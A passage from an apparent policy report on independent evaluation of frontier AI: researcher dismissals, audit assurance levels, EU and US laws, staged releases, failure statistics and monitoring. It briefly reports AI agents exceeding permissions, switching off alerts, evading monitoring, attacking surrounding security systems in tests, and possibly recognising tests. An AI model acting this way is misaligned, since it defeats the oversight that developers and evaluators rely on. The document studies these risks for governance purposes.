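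An OpenAI spokesperson said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

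The researchers published their account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details, and talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

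Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published evidence from its investigation, while the researchers have their reputations to defend and may not know everything OpenAI found. Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they had criticised the company.

Wang warned that other employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring appeared on 22 October, but the work was done in the summer, so it doesn't show how freely OpenAI's staff have spoken since the dismissals.

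Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, its silence about what they did could discourage others from speaking openly to evaluators. An engineer who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure which answers are allowed, and may say as little as possible. The evaluators could then take the engineer's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong and miss a fault. Before an evaluation starts, the developer should tell staff in writing who may speak to the evaluators and what they may share. It should also give specific written reasons to any employee it disciplines over those conversations.

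METR's proposal for private interviews would help only if the developer could not work out afterwards who said what. If only three engineers understand the software that monitors the coding agent, publishing a criticism of that software could reveal which engineer it came from. Evaluators can reduce this risk by interviewing all three and by finding documents or test results that support the criticism before they publish it.

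## Audits, levels of assurance and legal duties

When a developer chooses its evaluators and can withdraw their access, outside evaluation depends on the developer's goodwill. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to partly reduce this dependence by imposing legal duties, including a duty to undergo audits. An auditor may spend three weeks on one product or several years inspecting a whole company, so readers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves.

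### How an audit differs from a test

A test produces a result, such as a coding agent deleting files without permission in 5% of sessions. An auditor uses such results, along with other evidence, to form an opinion on whether a claim meets a standard. If the developer's published policy requires staff to review every blocked deletion within an hour, the auditor weighs logs, test results and interviews with the reviewers, then says whether the developer followed the policy, and with what level of confidence.

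Auditors in other industries describe their confidence as "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Limited assurance roughly means that the auditor found no sign that the claim was wrong, while reasonable assurance means that the auditor gathered enough evidence to conclude that it was right. Neither term describes how safe the company is, since an auditor can be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

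The standard that auditors apply is often the weakest part of an AI audit. Most AI risk-management standards predate frontier systems, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage those systems' risks. Auditors may therefore have to judge a developer against its own policy. For example, if the policy gave staff a week to review a blocked deletion, a developer that took six days would pass, even if six days was too slow.

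An auditor's correct findings about one system may also not hold for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the public coding agent and miss an internal version with wider permissions. The developer may add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when an agent carries out a harmful task as a series of innocent-looking steps. The public product may be well protected even though the model's weights are poorly secured. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

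### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish. The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues describe only what an evaluator receives, and the levels on the two scales do not correspond. For example, AAL-1 includes word probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for their second level.

| Level | Typical length | Access and evidence | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
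|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, raw reasoning, word probabilities, filters that auditors can switch off, some internal documents, the company's written assurances | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Several months or more | Adds grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of computing power and decisions, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
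| **AAL-3: high** | Several years | Adds white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

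At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities but accept most of the company's statements without checking them. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful evidence about one system, but it reveals little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some industries would not call such limited work an audit.

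AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, compare its records with what staff say happened, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. An AAL-1 auditor would read the coding agent's policy on blocked deletions, whereas an AAL-2 auditor could also pick 200 blocked deletions and check when staff reviewed each one. This could uncover negligence or selective reporting, provided the company did not falsify the records.

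At AAL-3, auditors can examine any part of the company and review major decisions as they happen. They also track the company's computing power, because a large undisclosed training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. A certificate would lapse automatically after an important change, and someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. Even so, a reader who believed the company would exploit any chance to deceive its auditors would not rely on AAL-3 for the most serious decisions.

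AAL-4 is meant to convince that reader. Brundage and colleagues borrow methods for verifying arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need this level of assurance to cooperate on AI safety. Auditors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and would offer rewards to employees who revealed hidden computing power.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which matched the best existing practice, as a baseline for frontier AI because auditors could already provide it. For developers of the most advanced systems, where an auditor's mistake could do the most harm, they proposed moving to AAL-2 soon. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were uncertain about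 both dates.

This is a sensible order, but a developer could meet the baseline while leaving its internal agents almost unexamined. If a developer gives powerful agents access to its code and computers, AAL-2 is the lowest level likely to reveal much about the risk. The cost estimates are very rough, and the paper gives no evidence that companies with higher-level audits have fewer serious incidents.

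### European rules on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary. Developers that do not sign it must still comply with the Act.

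Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have qualified outsiders test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. Developers must give them enough access, time and computing power. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests.

A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and have no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. The second is when the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra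 uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators could therefore make the rule much easier to meet.

Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires its developer to monitor it and give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its raw reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

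The Code also bars developers from training on these evaluators' tests without permission, and from retaliating against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. Developers can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would be exceptionally dangerous. These terms provide much of the safe harbour that researchers have requested.

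Developers still have considerable control. They write the selection criteria, and the Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators. The guaranteed access covers models on the market, so an evaluator could not use it to study an agent that only the developer's staff use. Access to a model also does not include the usage records needed to measure how often the model fails for customers.

The European Commission can go further than an invited evaluator. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a serious risk. It can also restrict or recall a model and impose fines.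 The Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so the effect of these powers will depend on how often it uses them and whether it has enough staff.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

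The Act requires that auditors have access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require them to read these materials on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The company can pay auditors, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credit or a separate business partnership would disqualify an auditor.

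The auditor's report must describe any important failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company must also describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret information. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may struggle to judge whether the redactions were justified.

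The audit mainly checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The framework has to cover topics such as security and the risks of internal use, but the company sets its own thresholds for danger. The auditor does not have to test any model. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Auditors can recommend improvements to the company's compliance policies, but the Act does not require the company to adopt them.

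The first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The fines alone are unlikely to change how a large company behaves, though a published finding that it broke its own rules might worry customers and investors.

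Illinois also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Deadlines like these might have prevented the delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal intrusion. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, or falls under another part, such as harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. A coding agent that deleted a small company's database would not normally qualify. Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify, since the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

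The Act protects employees responsible for handling safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not among the protected recipients. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak after he worked with METR, and an employee in a similar position could not rely on this provision to protect conversations with METR.

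### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's governor approved two more laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire a verifier. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate expert bodies as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). According to CIO Dive, these bodies can check whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues give 2029 as the deadline for registration.

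| Measure | Legal status | Role of outside evaluators | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | The Act is binding; signing the Code is voluntary | The Code requires outside tests, with exceptions, and free access after release | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit | 72 hours |
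| **California SB 53** | Binding since January 2026 | Developers disclose how far outsiders were involved | 15 days |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Binding from January 2027 | No required audit | 72 hours |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | Binding rules for verifiers and auditors | Developers can choose whether to use them | None |
| **White House accord** | Voluntary | Companies pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | None that is legally binding |

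Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If a large developer included its pledge in the safety framework that Illinois will require, the state could fine it from 2028 for breaking that pledge.

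Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 survey of US legislation shows that other states have been cautious. Connecticut has approved a trial with up to five verification bodies, while Virginia is studying whether such bodies would work. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by bodies licensed through the Department of Commerce.

### The case for licensed verification bodies

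Supporters of verification bodies want to combine the expertise of private evaluators with the authority of government. A licence would help customers recognise a competent evaluator, and the government could withdraw it for careless work. Private bodies may also recruit specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency. In a survey by Fathom, which promotes the idea, 67% of Americans viewed it favourably. This suggests public support but is not evidence that licensing improves safety.

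Kalkar and colleagues worry that companies will capture the system of independent evaluation before it is fully established, because the bodies that should set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes barely exist. If evaluators get used to working inside developers on the developers' terms, those terms may become the standard. The paper recommends that legislators, rather than the verifiers, decide which systems need checking and which risks justify regulation.

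Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But AI companies could try to capture this body too, especially if most people with the necessary expertise had worked for them. Publishing its decisions and limiting the number of industry employees on its board would help.

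Licensing could also encourage box-ticking. Evaluators may prefer methods that are easy to document, and developers may prepare their models for a fixed set of tests. An oversight body could reduce this risk by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits without knowing the first auditor's conclusions. If the second auditor regularly found serious faults that the first had missed, the body would know that licensing did not ensure thorough audits.

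Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version, purpose and group of users. A finding about the coding agent in a software company would not automatically apply to a hospital that connected it to patient records. Brundage and colleagues instead want conclusions about the whole developer. A company-wide audit can reveal weak monitoring or poorly protected weights, but the hospital also needs to know whether the agent is safe with its own records and staff. Neither approach can replace the other, and using both takes more work.

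There may be too few qualified people to carry out verification. The field consists of only a few dozen organisations, so a broad legal duty could lead developers to hire inexperienced firms or leave the best evaluators with little time for research. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve verification for higher-risk uses. An employer might need it when a model screens job applicants, but not when the same model drafts emails.

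California is creating a pool of approved verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them, so they may struggle to find enough work. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but there may not be enough competent auditors by then. Connecticut's small trial avoids both problems for now. The case for mandatory verification is therefore most convincing if it starts with a few high-risk systems and expands only as repeat audits show that verifiers are finding real faults.

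### Who has the means to evaluate

Even with a licence, an evaluator still needs a computer, a model to test and money to repeat the test the next year. Adan and colleagues distinguish between *design authority* (control over what to test and how) and *infrastructure authority* (control over the computers, data, funding and model access). They applied this distinction to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

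In some projects, African researchers supplied data or language skills for tests that others controlled. In others, they designed the evaluation but depended on outside resources to run or sustain it. In a third group, they largely controlled both the design and the infrastructure but lacked the resources to expand or continue the work. No project in which they controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved more than partial independence.

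Adan and colleagues found a similar division among government AI institutes, most of them in richer countries. The institutes leading each of three joint testing exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed, so wealth did not guarantee control over the design either.

The study cannot show how common each arrangement is in Africa, because it relies on public documents and a small sample that the researchers selected from more than 200 candidates. Some classifications are also debatable. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a charitable grant while it lasts, but only partly controls computing credit from a company, because the company can withdraw it. But an evaluator that needs another grant next year may still feel pressure to please its donor.

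Control over infrastructure matters most after deployment, when evaluators have to repeat tests to check a developer's fixes. Repeating them can be especially expensive in less widely used languages, because models often split the same sentence into more tokens in those languages and providers charge by the token. Changes in exchange rates make the cost harder to predict when researchers have to pay in dollars.

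The EU Code guarantees free access to models after release, which could help, but developers choose who receives it. Although the Code requires developers to provide computing power and engineering support for the outside tests in Appendix 3.5, it doesn't guarantee either after release. A government or charity could fund a shared computing centre for evaluators in several countries, with contracts long enough to cover repeated tests. Evaluators would still need the developer to agree that they can choose their own tests, publish the results and test again after an update.

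## Releasing a system in stages

In a *staged release*, the developer widens access to a new system in steps and decides after each step whether to continue. Evaluators who report before one of these decisions can influence it while relatively few people are exposed to any fault. An annual audit may come months after millions of people have started using the system.

### What defines a stage

A stage has five parts: who may use the system, what they may do with it, which safeguards apply, how long the stage lasts, and what would make the developer move on or go back. For example, a developer about to sell its coding agent could start with 40 software companies, allow the agent to work only on projects with a daily backup, and require an engineer to approve every deletion. The stage might last at least six weeks and 30,000 sessions. The developer would then admit more companies if nobody had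 permanently lost a file, but return the agent to internal use if it had switched off an alert.

The developer should write these conditions down before the stage begins, because once it has announced a launch date, it has a strong reason to dismiss a failure as minor. If a developer announces only a "limited preview", without saying what must happen before it widens access, nobody outside can tell whether it broke its own rules when it did so.

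It also helps to change one part at a time. If the developer admits 1,000 more companies and drops the approval step in the same week, either change could explain a rise in lost files.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

Staged release of language models began with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and several universities studied how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

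Outsiders contributed research, but OpenAI made each decision. It also had less control than it appeared to, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing power. Withholding a model delays access for less time if others can soon build a similar one.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that differed in model size. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could halt further releases but could not recall a model it had already published.

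Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out a wider range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let outsiders study more of a system but leave the developer with less control over it. This is a problem for independent evaluation because a developer cannot reverse a release at the levels that give researchers the most freedom.

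### Four releases in 2026

Anthropic decided in April not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi contrasts this specific danger with the general caution behind the GPT-2 delay. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their terms restrict the model's use to cybersecurity.

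Anthropic first released the model internally, letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February. Before that, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before internal use.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the release, so the company could presumably lift the restriction at its own discretion. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model, and Anthropic included their results in its overall risk assessment. The groups therefore had some influence on Anthropic's decision but no formal role in making it. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said it would ask reviewers, some of them external, whether its redactions were appropriate.

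People can disagree even about when the first stage begins. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic had given a few outside customers earlier access for research. If that counted as public deployment, Anthropic's duty to publish a risk discussion may have begun sooner. A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by defining "deployment" before giving anyone outside the company access.

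According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic later gave a successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners and sold Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety policy. On 3 September, OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations, and users on paid ChatGPT plans were due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Evaluators can find a common fault during a first stage that lasts only days, but they have little time to investigate it.

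OpenAI planned a slower release for advanced cybersecurity work, first to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the same model completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. An evaluator who had tested only the standard product would know very little about the system that the defenders were using.

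An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers assessed Astra's abilities in biology and hacking and tried to get past its safeguards. Their evidence sometimes differed from OpenAI's. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI still classed the model as Critical and did not use Irregular's result to justify a lower rating.

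OpenAI kept revising the system card after release. On 9 September it added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. Such an agent has more opportunities to fail than a chatbot that only responds to questions, so releasing one should count as a new stage even if it adds no customers.

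Customers can also stage a release themselves. OpenAI lets companies limit Astra to approved websites and applications at first and loosen the limits later. A company could use these limits to test the agent on its own work, regardless of what OpenAI had decided for other customers.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It went first to members of the Fairwind Program, a group of governments and trusted partners, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google vets these organisations, gives access only to approved teams and forbids them to share it (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*).

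Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google had continued testing in the meantime. Google also said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, which offers a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities (The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*). These accounts do not include the results that persuaded Google to widen access.

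OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch. But developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a shelved release may leave outsiders with less evidence than a completed release.

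| | First users | Who decided | Published evidence | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | More than 50 organisations, for cybersecurity only | Anthropic | System card and risk report | Tested the model; results fed into the risk assessment |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Selected organisations, with paying users due within days | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | System card | Tested abilities and safeguards |
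| **Gemini 4 Argon** | Governments and trusted partners, for two weeks | Google | Model card, according to CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* | No role in the decision reported |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | No public release | OpenAI | Press report of internal tests | No role in the decision reported |

Two of these four decisions, on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1, probably cost the developer sales, which suggests that developers don't always choose the faster release. However, the public is more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about one that went ahead despite a worrying test.

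### How many uses it takes to see a rare failure

How much a stage can reveal depends heavily on how much people use the system. If a failure has probability p in each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions on average, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of producing it. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 sessions. This number comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the probability of failure in each session and n is the number of sessions. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p.

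By the same rule, if 1,000 sessions produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. An agent that fails on average once in 500 sessions would still have about a 14% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure.

OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks taken from its employees' work. Astra received some flags for serious misbehaviour, roughly half as many as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if it had received none, that would have ruled out only rates above about one in 18,000. A different test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. If Astra's result came from 100 runs, it would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and Astra may also have recognised the test.

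These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If people notice only half of the failures, the evaluator needs twice as many uses.

| True failure rate | Uses needed if people notice every failure | If they notice half | If they notice one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
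| **Failures expected by then** | **3** | **6** | **15** |

The last row shows the main limit on using staged release to discover faults. A stage large enough to make finding a failure fairly certain will cause about three such failures on average, and more if people overlook some. That may be acceptable when a coding agent deletes files the customer can restore, but not when a failure could kill people. Developers have to look for failures that dangerous in isolated tests and block them with safeguards before the first stage.

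Short stages also need heavy use. To reach 300,000 sessions in two weeks, the length of Argon's restricted stage, a system would need more than 21,000 sessions a day.

The number of customers matters as well as the number of sessions. Suppose the coding agent fails only with a backup system that one company in 1,000 uses. A stage with 50 companies has about a 5% chance of including a company that uses it, and running the agent a million times at other companies would not reveal the failure.

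One failure in 300,000 sessions still leaves the true rate uncertain, since it is compatible with anything from about one in 54,000 to one in 12 million. This calculation assumes that evaluators fixed the number of sessions in advance. If they check the results repeatedly and can stop at any check, they need a different method.

### Why early stages mislead

Developers choose early users who are careful, skilled or easy to supervise. The engineers who tested Mythos Preview maintain some of the world's most important software and would probably notice a bad repair, but a small business that asks a coding agent to fix its website might not. In later stages, the failure rate may therefore rise while people notice a smaller share of the failures.

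A developer could make an early stage more representative by admitting applicants at random, and the applicants still waiting would provide a comparison group. Random admission would not suit the most dangerous functions, for which the developer has good reason to choose its users.

Attackers may be absent from the first stage or may choose to wait. Someone who finds a way past the safeguards while the system has 50 customers would do better to save the method for the general release, because using it earlier might reveal it and the developer could then fix the flaw. Little observed misuse in the first stage is therefore weak evidence about misuse after the general release.

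Professional testers can partly substitute for attackers. Four private firms tried to bypass Astra's safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI thinks some general methods will probably work against any model of this kind. It also lists stolen accounts of trusted users as a threat, so even a stage restricted to defenders may include an attacker.

Some harms appear only after a release stage has ended. A coding agent might leave a security flaw that criminals discover a year later, but at the end of a six-week trial the developer would count that session as a success. Developers should keep following the first customers after admitting others, and be ready to reconsider earlier release decisions when a delayed harm appears.

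Safeguards may also be stricter at first. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than the company ultimately wants, and it plans to make them more precise. A clean record under strict safeguards is good evidence for keeping them, but it doesn't show that looser ones would be safe.

### Going back, and why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, limit what it does or return customers to an older version. OpenAI also has a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end an individual conversation that looks seriously wrong.

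The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may cause harm before the monitor stops it. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Astra in one of its programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the conversation. An evaluator should therefore test the stop control separately in each product.

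Returning to an earlier model can also bring back old problems. If OpenAI replaced Astra with Sol because of a new fault, customers would return to a model that performed worse in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect security limits. The developer should decide before each stage which version it would return to and keep that version running. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as writing an exploit or putting faulty code into a customer's product.

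A developer cannot recall released weights, because people can copy them and run them on their own computers. Deleting the download page does not affect existing copies, and nobody has to install a safer version. Users can remove filters that run outside the model and can often fine-tune away its trained refusals. Restricting downloads to approved people may not help for long, as Meta found when its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023.

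Offering hosted access before releasing a model's weights would let a developer find ordinary faults while it can still withdraw the model. Hosted access would not show what people could do after fine-tuning the model without supervision, so before releasing the weights, the developer should be satisfied that the model is acceptable with every safeguard removed.

### A proposed package for evaluators at each gate

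A *gate* is the decision made between two stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that developers currently choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. In its report on outside assessments, the Forum says that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. An evaluator who receives the model and documentation after a gate decision can only comment on that decision.

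The table sets out a proposed design, not existing practice. The developer would give an independent evaluator the same kinds of evidence at every gate of the same type.

| Gate | What the evaluator receives | Reasons to wait or go back |
|---|---|---|
| **From internal use to selected customers** | The exact system customers will get, a helpful-only version, every serious internal incident and the number of sessions searched | The agent exceeded its permissions or avoided monitoring, and nobody has retested the repair |
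| **From selected to general customers** | Numbers of customers and sessions by type of work, all reported failures, a random sample of unflagged sessions, and the share of planted failures the monitor caught | The highest failure rate compatible with the evidence exceeds a limit set in advance |
| **From strict to looser safeguards** | Both versions, past attempts at misuse and examples of legitimate work that the safeguards blocked | The looser version allows serious harm that the strict one prevented |
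| **From hosted access to released weights** | Fine-tuning and white-box access, and a version without safeguards | The model would be unacceptable without its safeguards |

At every gate, the evaluator would also receive the written conditions for the stage, a list of changes made during it, and the access needed to retest earlier faults. Suppose nobody noticed an unrecoverable deletion in 30,000 sessions of the coding agent's first stage, and a test with planted failures suggested that people would notice only half of such deletions. The evaluator could then exclude deletion rates above about one in 5,000 sessions. If the developer had set its limit at one in 10,000, the agent would stay in the first stage until it had run 60,000 sessions in total with no deletion noticed.

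The evaluator would then state in writing which conditions the developer had met, which it had missed and which the evaluator could not check. The developer could correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, but not change the conclusion. The developer would still make the decision, but would publish the evaluator's statement and its own reply before widening access. A veto would give evaluators more power, but it would require legal authority and a way for developers to appeal.

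The main drawback is delay. If evaluators had spent 20 business days reviewing Argon's two-week restricted stage before Google widened access, that stage would have lasted about six weeks. Delay can itself do harm when a model helps defenders. Anthropic says, for example, that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software. Developers could reduce that harm by giving vetted defenders access first, and they could shorten the delay by sharing records throughout the stage so the evaluator doesn't start from nothing at the end. Minor updates could go through a shorter check.

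The evaluator should receive the package even when a developer cancels a release. The developer may continue to use the model internally, where the fault that stopped the launch could do as much damage.

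## Reviewing a system while it is in use and acting on the results

Release gates are scheduled, but a fault can appear partway through a stage or long after the last gate. In a *real-time review*, evaluators assess a system during deployment and report their findings while there is still time to change the system. Aid agencies, charities and vaccine regulators have worked this way for years, though the evidence that it improves their decisions is mixed.

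### Aid operations, social programmes and vaccines

Aid agencies began real-time evaluation because ordinary evaluations of an emergency often appeared after it was over. *Real-Time Evaluations of Humanitarian Action* (Cosgrave, Ramalingam and Beck, 2009), a guide from the humanitarian network ALNAP, describes how it works. A small team, which may include agency staff as well as outsiders, visits the operation for a few weeks while it is under way. The team interviews aid workers and the people they are helping. Before leaving, it discusses its findings with local managers, so the managers can act without waiting for the written report.

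A team working this fast has little time for surveys and can rarely measure the effects of the aid. The evidence that real-time evaluation helps comes mostly from practitioners' own reviews. They describe some quick changes, but also teams that arrived too late and recommendations that nobody was responsible for carrying out. There appears to be no controlled comparison of operations with and without real-time evaluation.

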